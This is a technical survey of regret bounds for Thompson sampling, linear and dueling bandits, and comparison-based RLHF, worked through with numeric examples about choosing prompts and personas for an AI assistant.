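*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) was the first paper to prove that the method's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of conversations $T$. For two arms whose success probabilities differ by $\Delta$, the regret bound is of order $\ln T/\Delta+1/\Delta^3$. The dependence on $T$ is right, but the constants are loose. The proof allows for $24\ln T/\Delta^2$ showings of the worse arm before treating that arm's posterior as settled. With success rates of 70 and 60 percent and 10,000 conversations, this is about 22,000 showings, more than twice the number of conversations.

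Kaufmann and colleagues then matched the Lai-Robbins bound. With $\Delta_a=\theta^*-\theta_a$, they proved that for every $\epsilon>0$

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le(1+\epsilon)\sum_{a:\,\theta_a<\theta^*}\frac{\Delta_a(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{D(\theta_a,\theta^*)}+C,$$

where $C$ depends on $\epsilon$ and the success probabilities but not on $T$. Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, no rule covered by the Lai-Robbins theorem can have a better leading term. This settled a question that had been open since Thompson's paper of 1933. Thompson sampling is not unique in this respect, because some refined UCB rules also reach the bound, but it did better than those rules in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations.

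The constant $C$ can be large. For the prompts with rates of 70 and 60 percent and $\epsilon=0.1$, one of its terms allows 2,500 extra showings of the worse prompt, about six times as many as the leading term. The theorem therefore describes the long run and gives the company no useful figure for its first 10,000 conversations.

Another kind of bound holds for all success probabilities at once. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* proves that with $K$ arms the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, while no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$. Regret is largest when the gap between the success probabilities is moderate. If two prompts are almost equally good, showing the worse one adds little regret, and if they are far apart, it soon becomes clear which is better. With two prompts and 10,000 conversations, the gap that causes the most regret is of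 order $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, or about three percentage points.

### Why the best prompt gets another chance

UCB rules are easier to analyse than Thompson sampling. A prompt that the learner has rarely shown gets a large bonus, so a UCB rule is certain to come back to it. Thompson sampling has no bonus, and an unlucky start can keep the best prompt's draws low for a long time. Agrawal and Goyal point out that if the best prompt has few ratings, the learner may keep choosing a worse prompt with high probability, even after the worse prompt has received many ratings. The proof must therefore show that the best prompt keeps enough chance of a high draw.

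Suppose one prompt pleases 70 percent of customers and the other is already known to please 60 percent. If the first three customers who see the better prompt all press thumbs down, its posterior is Beta(1,4). The learner then shows it again only when a draw from that posterior exceeds 0.6, which has probability $0.4^4$, or about 2.6 percent. On average, the learner shows the worse prompt 38 times before that happens and loses 3.8 approvals. If the first five customers all press thumbs down, the average wait is 243 conversations.

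Such streaks are rare enough that the average wait stays small. Each further thumbs down makes the wait about 2.5 times as long, but only 30 percent of customers press thumbs down on the better prompt. A streak's contribution to the average wait therefore shrinks by a quarter with each added thumbs down, since $2.5\times0.3=0.75$. The contribution also shrinks for any other two rates, because customers are always less likely to press thumbs down on the better prompt than on the worse one.

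*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* turns this idea into an inequality. Pick a threshold between the two success probabilities, and let $p$ be the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds it. As long as the worse arm's average and draw are both below suitable thresholds,

$$P(\text{worse arm shown})\le\frac{1-p}{p}\,P(\text{best arm shown}).$$

Each showing of the best arm adds a rating, and the expected value of $(1-p)/p$ falls exponentially as these ratings accumulate. The sum of this factor over all showings of the best arm bounds how often the learner can choose a worse arm.

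The proofs treat thumbs up and thumbs down as coin tosses with fixed probabilities, but they also cover scores between 0 and 1. Agrawal and Goyal convert a score of 0.8, for example, into a success with probability 0.8 and a failure otherwise, and update the counts as usual. Xu and colleagues' memory controller instead adds 0.8 to the success count and 0.2 to the failure count. This avoids the extra noise of a coin toss, but the proof doesn't cover it.

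### Regret averaged over the prior

The bounds so far hold for any fixed success probabilities and do not assume that the prior is right. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) instead studies Bayesian regret. It assumes that the true success probabilities are drawn from the learner's prior, and it averages regret over those draws.

Their argument relates the expected cost of a conversation to the information that it provides about which arm is best. Write $A^*$ for the best arm. The learner's uncertainty about it is the entropy

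$$H(A^*)=-\sum_a P(A^*=a)\ln P(A^*=a),$$

which is 0 when the learner is certain and $\ln K$ when $K$ arms are equally likely to be best. Let $I_t$ be the amount by which the learner expects the entropy to fall after conversation $t$. The information ratio is

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret in conversation }t)^2}{I_t}.$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the information ratio as roughly the loss per bit of information gained about the best arm. When the ratio is small, the learner can expect a large loss only in conversations from which it also expects to learn a lot.

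For the two prompts from the start, with posteriors Beta(4,2) for A and Beta(1,2) for B, Thompson sampling's expected regret in the next conversation is 1/14, and its square is about 0.0051. A rating of A lowers the entropy by 0.0099 on average, and a rating of B, which has fewer ratings, lowers it by 0.0391. Thompson sampling picks A with probability 6/7 and B with probability 1/7, so $I_t$ is about 0.0141 and the ratio of squared regret to $I_t$ is 0.36.

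If the ratio never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$, a bound on total regret takes only a few steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{I_t}\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}I_t}\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

The equality rearranges the definition of the ratio, and the first inequality replaces each $\Gamma_t$ with its upper bound. The second inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz, since for a given total of information, the sum of the square roots is largest when every conversation provides the same amount. The last step holds because the learner cannot gain more information about the best arm than it lacked at the start.

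It remains to find a ceiling, and here Russo and Van Roy use the fact that Thompson sampling chooses each arm with exactly the probability that it is best. The expected regret is therefore

$$\sum_a P(A^*=a)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_a\mid A^*=a]-\mathbb{E}[r_a]\Big),$$

where $r_a$ is the rating that arm $a$ would receive. Each bracket is the amount by which the expected rating of an arm would rise if the learner found out that this arm was the best. If the rise is large, a rating of that arm is also good evidence about whether it is the best. Pinsker's inequality makes this precise: if a piece of news shifts the expected rating by $x$, the divergence between the two distributions of ratings is at least $2x^2$. Summing over $K$ arms gives $\Gamma_t\le K/2$, and hence

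$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

Over 10,000 conversations, the bound is 83 lost approvals for two prompts with flat priors and 232 for six personas that are equally likely to be best. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one also depends on what the company already knows. If past data make one of the six personas 90 percent likely to be best and the others 2 percent each, the bound drops to 121.

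The bound also helps to judge when exploration is worthwhile. Starting from the posteriors Beta(4,2) and Beta(1,2), a company that always shows A loses 1/42 of a thumbs up per conversation on average. The bound for Thompson sampling is $\sqrt{0.41\,T}$, which is lower than $T/42$ only when $T$, the number of conversations ahead, exceeds about 720. Thompson sampling may do better than always showing A much sooner, since this is only an upper bound on its loss. But for an assistant that expects 50 ratings from a user, the theorem gives no reason to explore.

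Theorists have since removed the logarithmic factor that the entropy brings in, but the new bounds are smaller only when there are many prompts to choose from. Russo and Van Roy cite a bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$ by Bubeck and Liu, which has the best possible order. For two prompts and 10,000 conversations, it allows 1,980 lost approvals, compared with 83 under the entropy bound, and it is the smaller of the two only with more than $10^{170}$ prompts. *A Bit Better?* (2021) measures information differently and removes a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K/4}$ from Russo and Van Roy's bound, which is an improvement only with 55 or more prompts.

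For a linear model with $d$ weights, Russo and Van Roy prove that the information ratio is at most $d/2$, however many arms there are. For the 60 combinations of agent settings, with their 12 weights, the bound over 1,000 conversations is 157 lost approvals, compared with 350 when each combination has its own count. Over 50 conversations the bound is 35, which guarantees very little. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends the method to very large numbers of arms. Since similar arms have similar values, a learner can achieve low regret by learning the weights approximately, which takes far less information than learning them exactly. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) applies the information ratio to models in which a logistic curve links the features to a yes-or-no rating.

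The meaning of a low Bayesian regret depends on the product. If an assistant learns each user's taste separately, and the prior describes how tastes vary across its users, then Bayesian regret is the average loss per user. Users with rare tastes may still lose much more than the average. A company that chooses one prompt for all its customers faces a single set of true success probabilities, so an average over other possible sets is of little use to it. It needs a bound that holds for every possible set, called a worst-case or frequentist bound.

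### The price of a linear model

Thompson sampling's worst-case regret bound is as good as that of standard UCB rules for separate counts, but worse for linear models. Agrawal and Goyal proved that, with high probability, the regret of their linear version is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the number of arms is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee better than order $d\sqrt{T}$, which linear UCB rules achieve up to logarithmic factors.

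| Up to constants and logarithmic factors | Separate counts for $K$ arms | Linear model with $d$ weights |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, average over a correct prior | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| Thompson sampling, worst case | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, with a widened posterior |
| UCB, worst case | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ |

With 12 weights, the extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is about 3.5. Agrawal and Goyal also prove a bound with $\sqrt{\ln N}$ in place of $\sqrt{d}$, where $N$ is the number of arms. For 60 combinations, this factor is about 2.

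The worst-case proof needs the widened posterior described earlier, whose standard deviation includes a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. The standard argument requires that a draw be optimistic with some fixed probability, meaning that it rates the best arm at least as high as its true value. With 12 weights, the error in the estimates typically has a length of about $\sqrt{12}$, or 3.5 standard deviations, and in the worst case all of it lowers the estimate for the best arm. A random draw lands about as far from the estimate, but in a random direction, so usually little of the deviation raises the best arm's value. A draw from an ordinary posterior would correct such an error only about once in 3,800 draws. Making the standard deviation $\sqrt{12}$ times as large raises this to about one draw in six.

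The widening is more than a convenience for the proof. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, give examples in which ordinary linear Thompson sampling, without the widening, loses a constant amount per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $d$. In these examples, the learner assumes a slightly wrong variance for the noise or the prior, and a carefully arranged series of early choices then biases its estimates. In each later round, it chooses between an arm whose features are all zero and another arm that is often better but looks much worse because of the bias. The learner keeps choosing the zero-feature arm, whose ratings cannot correct the bias.

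The failure can occur even if the ratings are less noisy than the learner assumes. Hamidi and Bayati note that the standard linear UCB rule doesn't have this weakness. An agent can have a similar problem. In the earlier example with two habits, every feature of the behaviour "neither concise nor checking first" is zero, so its ratings provide no evidence about either habit. Adding a constant feature would not solve the problem, because further ratings of that behaviour would mainly improve the estimate of the constant.

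Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, interpret the widening as discounting evidence. They raise the likelihood of each rating to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1/d$ and $d=12$ weights, it takes 12 ratings to move the posterior as far as one rating normally would. This choice gives the bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, still the best known in this general setting, whereas the bound for a fixed $\alpha$ grows exponentially with $d$. They also prove a matching lower bound for $\alpha$ proportional to $1/d$, so the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the discounting and not from a flaw in the analysis.

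Ordinary Thompson sampling does not always need this protection. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) proves a bound of order $d\sqrt{T}\ln T$ without any widening, for sets of arms that are smooth and strongly convex, such as a solid ball. In such a set, a small change in the drawn weights changes the chosen arm only slightly, and the new arm has nearly the same expected rating. Even draws that are not optimistic then provide useful information. A developer could meet this condition with continuous dials for tone, length and formality and a limit on their combined strength, but not with a menu of 60 separate combinations.

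Theorists know less about yes-or-no ratings when the probability of a "yes" depends on features through a logistic curve. *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (2026) proves a bound for this case, but the bound applies only after a warm-up period.

One argument for Thompson sampling over linear UCB is speed. When the arms fill a region with many dimensions, finding the arm with the highest optimistic estimate can be intractable, whereas Thompson sampling only has to find the best arm for one set of weights. This advantage disappears for a controller with 60 combinations, which can calculate all 60 optimistic estimates almost instantly. In theory, UCB or a moderately widened posterior is then the better choice. Hamidi and Bayati show that a constant amount of widening, up to logarithmic factors, is enough if the best arm varies sufficiently from round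 to round.

### What the proofs assume

All of these theorems assume that an arm's average rating, given the features, never changes, and most assume that ratings are independent of each other. The average can change when users tire of a joke, when a provider updates the language model, or when someone reacts strategically to the agent, for example in a negotiation. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) cites a proof that Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to $T$ against an opponent whose moves prevent it from learning the payoffs. The paper's own bound of order $\sqrt T$ applies to games in which one learner chooses both sides' moves.

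The theorems also differ in how much of the learner's model has to be right. With separate counts, the worst-case bounds hold for any ratings between 0 and 1, even though the learner starts from a flat prior that may describe the product poorly. Agrawal and Goyal's linear bound does not require normally distributed noise, but it does require the average rating to be exactly linear in the features. Russo and Van Roy's bounds require the whole prior to be correct. All the theorems measure success by the rating itself, so an answer that gets a thumbs up through flattery counts as a success.

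Agrawal and Goyal also assume in their theorems that each rating arrives before the next choice, so the theorems do not cover delays, such as when ratings come in batches. They cite experiments in which Thompson sampling coped with delays better than other methods, and suggest that random draws make the learner less likely to keep repeating a bad early choice while it waits for ratings.

### Actions with lasting effects

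Bandit theory also assumes that a choice affects only its own rating and that the next conversation takes place whatever happened in this one, but customers can leave. Suppose each thumbs down carries a 5 percent risk of losing a customer who would otherwise have come back for 100 more conversations, with a 70 percent approval rate. Showing a prompt with 60 percent approval instead of one with 70 percent then loses an average of 0.1 approvals now and 0.35 later, which together are 4.5 times the loss in the bandit model.

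Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, drop the assumption and let an action affect everything the agent later observes and all its later rewards. The agent starts with a countable list of candidate environments and a prior over them. Each candidate fully describes how actions lead to observations and rewards, and the list must include the true environment. The procedure has three steps.

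1. Draw one environment from the posterior.
2. Follow the best plan for that environment until the rewards beyond that point matter little.
3. Draw again.

The agent sticks with a draw because some plans yield rewards only if it completes them. How long it does so depends on how much it discounts future rewards. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the steps after about the first 300 make up less than 5 percent of the total weight. The agent may therefore act for 300 steps on a guess that has low probability under its posterior.

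Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment on the list. The agent keeps drawing any candidate that holds a fixed share of the posterior, and a candidate loses that share if its plan leads to results other than the ones it predicts. In the long run, the agent therefore draws almost only candidates that are right about the outcomes of both their own plans and the best plan, so their plans must be nearly as good as the best one. An agent that always takes the action with the highest average value under its current beliefs has no such guarantee, because it may explore too little to overcome a bad prior. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a rate is probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

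The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because "best achievable" means best from the agent's present situation. If an agent deletes the only copy of a user's files while exploring, the best achievable value drops too, and the agent still counts as optimal if it acts as well as possible from then on. Regret is measured against an agent that acted well from the beginning, so it includes the loss.

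No algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than $T$ in every environment, because an agent can get stuck in traps "from which it is unable to recover" (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). Suppose an agent must first press one of two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 in every later step, the other gives 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, it presses the wrong button with probability at least one half in one of the two possible arrangements, so its expected regret there is at least about $T/2$.

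Leike and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than $T$ if the discounting meets some minor conditions and the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that no early mistake permanently lowers what the agent can still achieve. An agent can usually recover from choosing the wrong tone, but often can't recover from sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file.

Thompson sampling is especially unsuited to irreversible actions because it chooses an action according to the probability that it is best, regardless of how bad it would be otherwise. An action with a 1 percent chance of being best is chosen 1 percent of the time, whether its likely result is mild annoyance or the loss of all the user's files. If nothing else changes the posterior, the agent has a 63 percent chance of trying that action at least once in 100 tasks. A developer who wants to rely on the ordinary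 regret bounds therefore has to remove irreversible actions before the draw, as Jin and colleagues do with forbidden combinations.

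## What is proved when users compare two answers

When a user sees two answers, one may be excellent and the other poor. Whether that pair counts as a loss depends on what the user does with it, so theorists use several versions of regret. Write $u^*$ for the utility of the best available answer, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the utilities of the two on screen. For a single comparison:

- weak regret is $u^*-\max(u_1,u_2)$, the shortfall of the better answer;
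- average regret is $u^*-(u_1+u_2)/2$, the mean shortfall of both;
- strong regret, in its simplest form, is 0 if both answers are the best one and 1 otherwise.

Suppose prompts A, B and C produce answers with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Pair shown | Weak | Average | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

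Weak regret fits a product whose users read two answers, such as drafts of an email, and keep the better one. Average regret fits better if a poor second answer wastes the user's time or damages their trust. Strong regret counts every comparison in which the product is still experimenting, even when the experiment is mild.

Weak regret assumes that the user ends up with the better answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user who chooses between the best answer and one whose utility is lower by $g$ picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^g)$. If that choice is a mistake and not a matter of taste, the expected loss per comparison is $g/(1+e^g)$. This is at most 0.28 units of utility, because large mistakes are rare and small ones lose little utility.

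Whether total regret keeps growing depends on how regret is defined. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) presents Winner Stays, an algorithm that scores each arm (here, a prompt) by its wins minus its losses and shows the two with the highest scores. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) adds that ties go to arms from the previous comparison. Once the best prompt has a clear lead, it appears in every comparison while the other prompts take turns as its opponent. Weak regret is zero whenever the best prompt is one of the two shown, so the expected total never exceeds a fixed bound, however long the product runs. With $N$ arms in a consistent order of quality, that bound is of order $N\log N$. Strong regret for a variant of the algorithm grows like $N\log T$ over $T$ comparisons.

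*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) lowers the weak-regret bound to order $N$ and explains that this goal is easier because one of the two slots can be used to exploit while the other is used to explore. By this measure, Puech and colleagues' tutor could have zero regret even though it always shows two different personas.

### The bound for Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu use a form of average regret that scores each arm by the share of its opponents that it beats, not by utility. For $K$ arms they prove that the regret of Double Thompson Sampling is at most of order $K^2\log T$. If one arm beats all the others, the bound improves to order $K\log T+K^2\log\log T$. No algorithm can avoid growth of order $\log T$. The proof assumes that preferences are stable and unaffected by the order of the answers on screen, and that no two arms are exactly tied.

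These bounds are loose for a product with a few prompts. Suppose the best of six prompts wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others and is the strongest opponent each of them has. After 10,000 comparisons, the terms in the better bound that grow like $\log T$ add up to about 11,700. Regret can't exceed 1 per comparison, or 10,000 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing. After 100,000 comparisons, the same terms add up to about 14,600, or 15 percent of the maximum regret.

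About four fifths of each figure comes from the part of the proof that relies on confidence bounds. Wu and Liu expect their bounds to be loose, and their algorithm did much better in simulations. These used preference probabilities from Microsoft search data, with five ranking methods as the arms. In one test, three methods tied for first place, each beating three of the other four. A version of the algorithm that breaks such ties by estimated future regret had less than a tenth of the regret of a UCB rule. Its regret was also steadier, with a standard deviation of 13 percent of the mean, compared with almost 200 percent for its closest competitor.

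### Draws that lean towards optimism

When every request brings new answers, the same pair never comes up twice, so separate counts for each pair are useless. The learner needs a model of utility instead. In linear models, however, the worst-case bound for Thompson sampling is weaker than the one for UCB by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to draws that are not optimistic enough. It proposes tilting the posterior towards weights that predict a high rating for the best answer to past requests.

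Li and colleagues adapt this idea to comparisons. They draw two sets of weights independently, one for each answer. In comparison $s$, let $w_s$ be the winner, $l_s$ the loser and $o_s$ the answer that came from the other draw. The distribution for one of the draws is

$$p(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\prod_s \sigma\big(u_\theta(w_s)-u_\theta(l_s)\big)^{\rho}\,\exp\Big(\mu\max_a\big[u_\theta(a)-u_\theta(o_s)\big]\Big),$$

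where $p_0$ is the prior and $a$ ranges over the answers available in that round. With $\rho=1$ and $\mu=0$, this is the ordinary posterior. The exponential is the "feel-good" term. It gives more weight to utility functions under which some available answer would have beaten $o_s$ by a wide margin.

To see why the term helps, let $u$ be the true utility and $\hat u$ the drawn one. The learner shows $a_1$, the best answer under $\hat u$, next to $a_2$ from the other draw. With $a^*$ for the truly best answer, the shortfall $u(a^*)-u(a_1)$ equals

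$$\big[(\hat u(a_1)-\hat u(a_2))-(u(a_1)-u(a_2))\big]-\big[(\hat u(a_1)-\hat u(a_2))-(u(a^*)-u(a_2))\big].$$

The first bracket is the draw's error about the two answers on screen, which further comparisons reduce. The second is the draw's optimism, meaning how far its best lead over $a_2$ exceeds the true best lead. A pessimistic draw makes the second bracket negative, which adds to the loss, and comparing the answers on screen may not correct the pessimism. The feel-good term makes such draws less likely. The formula uses only leads over $a_2$, which suits feedback that reveals only differences. Because $a_2$ comes from an independent draw, the proof can also average over the two draws separately.

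Li and colleagues prove that expected average regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can guarantee better when the answers' features fill a ball. This removes the extra $\sqrt d$, but the constants are large. With 12 weights, a uniform prior and utilities between −1 and 1, the explicit bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about seven million comparisons have been made.

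The tilt the theorem prescribes is also slight. With the same utilities and a planned 2,500 comparisons, $\mu$ is about 0.0007. Suppose one utility function gives the best available answer a lead that is larger by 1 in every round than another function does. The term multiplies the first function's weight relative to the second by only 1.08 after 100 comparisons, and by 6.3 after all 2,500. It would have little effect on an assistant with a few dozen comparisons per user. In Li and colleagues' simulations, with 5 to 15 weights and 32 arms, the algorithm performed well even without the term, which surprised them. The term therefore protects against a bad case that their simulations did not produce.

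### Lopsided choices teach little

If a user picks one answer over another nearly every time, the learner gains almost no information from another such choice about how large the gap is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Suppose the true gap is 5 and the learner's estimate is 4. The corresponding preference rates are 99.3 and 98.2 percent, which are hard to tell apart. If the true gap is 1 and the estimate is 0, the rates are 73 and 50 percent, and each comparison provides about 23 times as much evidence of the error.

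The constant $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(g)$ over all possible utility gaps $g$, where $\sigma'(g)=\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$ is the slope of the logistic curve. If utilities lie between $-S$ and $S$, gaps can reach $2S$, so $\kappa$ grows like $e^{2S}$.

| $S$ | Largest gap | How often users pick the better answer at that gap | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 57 |
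| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

Earlier regret bounds for linear utilities multiply $d\sqrt T$ by $\kappa$. Li and colleagues' bound has a factor of $e^S$, roughly $\sqrt\kappa$, which they treat as a constant in their summary.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove $\kappa$ from the leading term with GINOP, their rule that picks both answers together by estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap. For linear utilities its average regret is, up to constants and logarithms,

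$$2d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3.$$

The proof first shows that the regret of each comparison is at most the learner's uncertainty about the gap between the two answers shown. It then uses the fact that the best pair is the best answer compared with itself, where the gap is zero and the slope reaches its maximum of 1/4. As regret shrinks, both answers approach the best one, and comparisons become as informative as they can be. The difference between the slope at the current pair and 1/4 depends on the remaining regret, so $\kappa$ appears only in a correction that becomes negligible in the long run.

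Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result with a different rule. It picks one answer greedily, then favours a second answer that has a high estimated utility and whose comparison with the first varies widely among the utility functions that fit the data. Rounds with large errors may still add regret that is exponential in the range of utilities, but the number of such rounds grows only like $\log T$. Both results are for optimistic rules, and neither paper proves the same for Thompson sampling.

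With 12 weights and $S=5$, the second term of the GINOP bound is larger than the first until about 2.5 trillion comparisons. With $S=1$, it is larger until about 470,000. These figures overstate how many comparisons a learner needs to choose well, because a few are enough to show that a prompt losing 99.995 percent of them is worse. Measuring how much worse it is takes far longer. In simulations by Ben Yahmed and colleagues with 30 arms, ten weights and 2,000 comparisons, GINOP had lower regret than feel-good Thompson sampling.

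They conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct rewards, in the sense that the leading term of their bound grows at the same rate as the best bound for learning from numerical ratings. By a rough calculation, comparing two equally good answers gives as much information about their difference as scoring each one numerically with a noise of 1.4 utility units. If the answers differ by 4 units, the equivalent noise rises to 5.3. Comparisons are therefore most useful between good answers, which an assistant should be focusing on anyway. The efficiency result assumes that users follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the true utility function is among those the learner considers.

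### Thompson sampling for training the model itself

Developers also use comparisons to retrain language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) studies a version in which users compare two complete attempts at a task of $H$ steps. The learner has a prior over value functions, which predict the future reward of each action in each situation. In each round, it takes these steps:

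1. Draw a value function from the posterior.
2. Make one attempt with the best policy for that function.
3. Make the other attempt with the policy from the previous round.
4. Ask the user which attempt is better, and update the posterior.

Each policy is thus used once as the newer attempt and once as the older one, so counting the older attempt's regret at most doubles the total. Total regret grows like $\sqrt T$, but here $\kappa$ multiplies the leading term. Feng and Fu put $\kappa$ at 2 for the logistic curve, but the curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so $\kappa$ must be at least 4. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the total rewards of two attempts can differ by up to $H$, and $\kappa$ grows like $e^H$. For a ten-step task, $\kappa$ is again about 22,000.

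The theorem also needs a class of value functions that is closed under planning and posterior averaging. Feng and Fu acknowledge that even a finite class may grow so large under this requirement that the bound becomes proportional to $T$. They identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck and report no experiments. Their result shows that Thompson sampling can in principle learn multi-step behaviour from comparisons, but it gives developers little reason to choose Thompson sampling over a simpler method.

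### When greedy learning is enough

RLHF usually rewards a model for staying close to a reference model, often the version before training on preferences. If $\pi$ is the new model's distribution over answers and $\pi_0$ the reference model's, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[R]-\frac1\eta D(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $R$ is the reward, between 0 and 1, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A small $\eta$ keeps the model close to the reference. The best policy is known in advance except for $R$:

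$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta R(a)}.$$

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can put its current estimate of $R$ into this formula, with no posterior draw or bonus for uncertainty, and have its regret grow only like $\log T$. Earlier work on general preferences, which may contain cycles, relied on deliberate optimism and implied only a $\sqrt T$ regret bound.

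A "greedy" learner here treats its estimates as correct, but it doesn't always give the answer with the highest estimate. The formula keeps every answer's probability within a factor of $e^\eta$ of its probability under the reference model. A poor estimate therefore can't rule out an answer, whereas it can rule out a prompt when a learner chooses greedily between prompts.

This random variation lowers the average reward, but the theorem's regret does not count that loss, because it compares the learner with the best regularised policy, not the best answer. Suppose there are six personas with equal probability under the reference policy, and one has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. Even when the rewards are known exactly, the regularised policy behaves as follows.

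| $\eta$ | Share of the best persona | Reward lost per conversation | Factor $e^\eta$ in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.65 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.20 | 20 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.03 | 148 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 0.0002 | 22,026 |

Increasing $\eta$ makes the policy show fewer poor personas, but it also weakens the guarantee until it is nearly useless. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that part of this trade-off is unavoidable in the related problem of learning from ratings. Once $\eta$ exceeds about $\sqrt{T/K}$, every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem, up to logarithmic factors, just as it would without regularisation. With nine arms ($K = 9$) and 900 ratings ($T = 900$), the threshold is about 10.

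The comparisons also involve exploration that the theorem doesn't count. Wu and colleagues take one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference model, but count regret only for the policy's answer. In the example with $\eta=5$, the average regret of the two answers shown is 0.43 per comparison and never shrinks, because five in six reference answers are poor. Weak regret, which counts only the better answer, is 0.03. Greedy learning therefore suits settings where users keep the better of two answers or where paid raters see them, but its regret is high where every answer counts. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six possible answers and $\eta=1$, the greedy learner had slightly higher regret than the optimistic rules.

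Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses an easier measure of regret, the reward a product would lose if it always gave the answer that the current estimate ranks highest. The measure ignores the quality of the two answers being compared, which both come from the regularised policy. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy learning stays below a fixed number however long it runs. If the answers in every comparison come from the reference model instead, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

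This is consistent with the logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins, which arises because each further check on a worse arm adds regret. Here, as with weak regret, the checks add none. Since the policy keeps sampling every answer, evidence against any wrong ranking accumulates at a steady rate. The probability of a wrong top answer therefore shrinks exponentially, and its sum over all rounds is finite.

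The evidence accumulates steadily only if the best answer leads by a fixed margin. Kang's theorem requires such a margin for every reward function that the learner considers, not just for the true one. An ordinary linear model doesn't meet this requirement, because it allows all weights to be zero, which ties every answer. Kang points out that the model in the paper's simulation doesn't meet it either. For that simulation, Kang generated random problems until one, the 47th, had a lead of at least 0.2 in every context. The loss of the top-ranked answer then fell to almost zero well before round 100.

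Even with a margin, the fixed number can be enormous. Suppose rewards lie within 1 of their average, $\eta=1$, and a wrong ranking is about as easy to detect as the difference between a 73 and a 50 percent preference. The theorem's formula then gives a bound hundreds of millions of times the largest possible loss. The simulation is better evidence of the method's speed than the bound, but it covers only one well-separated problem. Without a margin, the loss per answer may still be small, since confusing two nearly equal answers loses little reward, but Kang's proof no longer limits the total loss.

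The theorems of Kang and of Wu and colleagues also assume that the true reward function is in the class of functions the learner considers. If it isn't, neither theorem applies, and collecting more comparisons cannot add it to the class.

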